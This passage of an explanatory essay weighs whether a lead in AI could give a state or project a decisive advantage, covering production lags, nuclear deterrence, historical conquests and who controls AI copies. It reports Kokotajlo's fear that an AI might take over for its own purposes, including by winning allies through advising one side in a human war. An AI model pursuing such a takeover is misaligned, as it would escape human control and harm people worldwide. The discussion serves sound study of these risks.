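The leader would have to turn its better AI into a capability its rivals couldn't counter before they caught up. Slow physical production makes this difficult. If a new weapon takes two years to build in large numbers, a rival six months behind will have an equally good design a year and a half before the leader's weapons are ready. A leader with a short lead would therefore have to rely mainly on cyberattacks, persuasion, better strategy or slowing the rival down. Its AI would also need to be good at those things, but the best evidence of rapid progress so far is for well-specified tasks such as programming.

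Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Wildeford and Delaney think states could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate even against a country with superintelligence. A decisive advantage would then require finding and disabling those forces, or shooting down whatever they launched.

Historical examples support both answers. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. One reader of KatjaGrace's guide doubts that the few bombs it had could have defeated the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. Another reader points to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Disease and many local allies greatly helped the Spanish. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one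 side in a war between human factions.

It also matters who controls the AI. KatjaGrace notes that all the copies of one AI might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different people could control different copies. If nobody can control them, the company that built the AI gains no power from its lead. Kokotajlo mainly fears that an AI in the leading project would take over for its own purposes. A project that did keep control could choose to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects instead of using its advantage for conquest.
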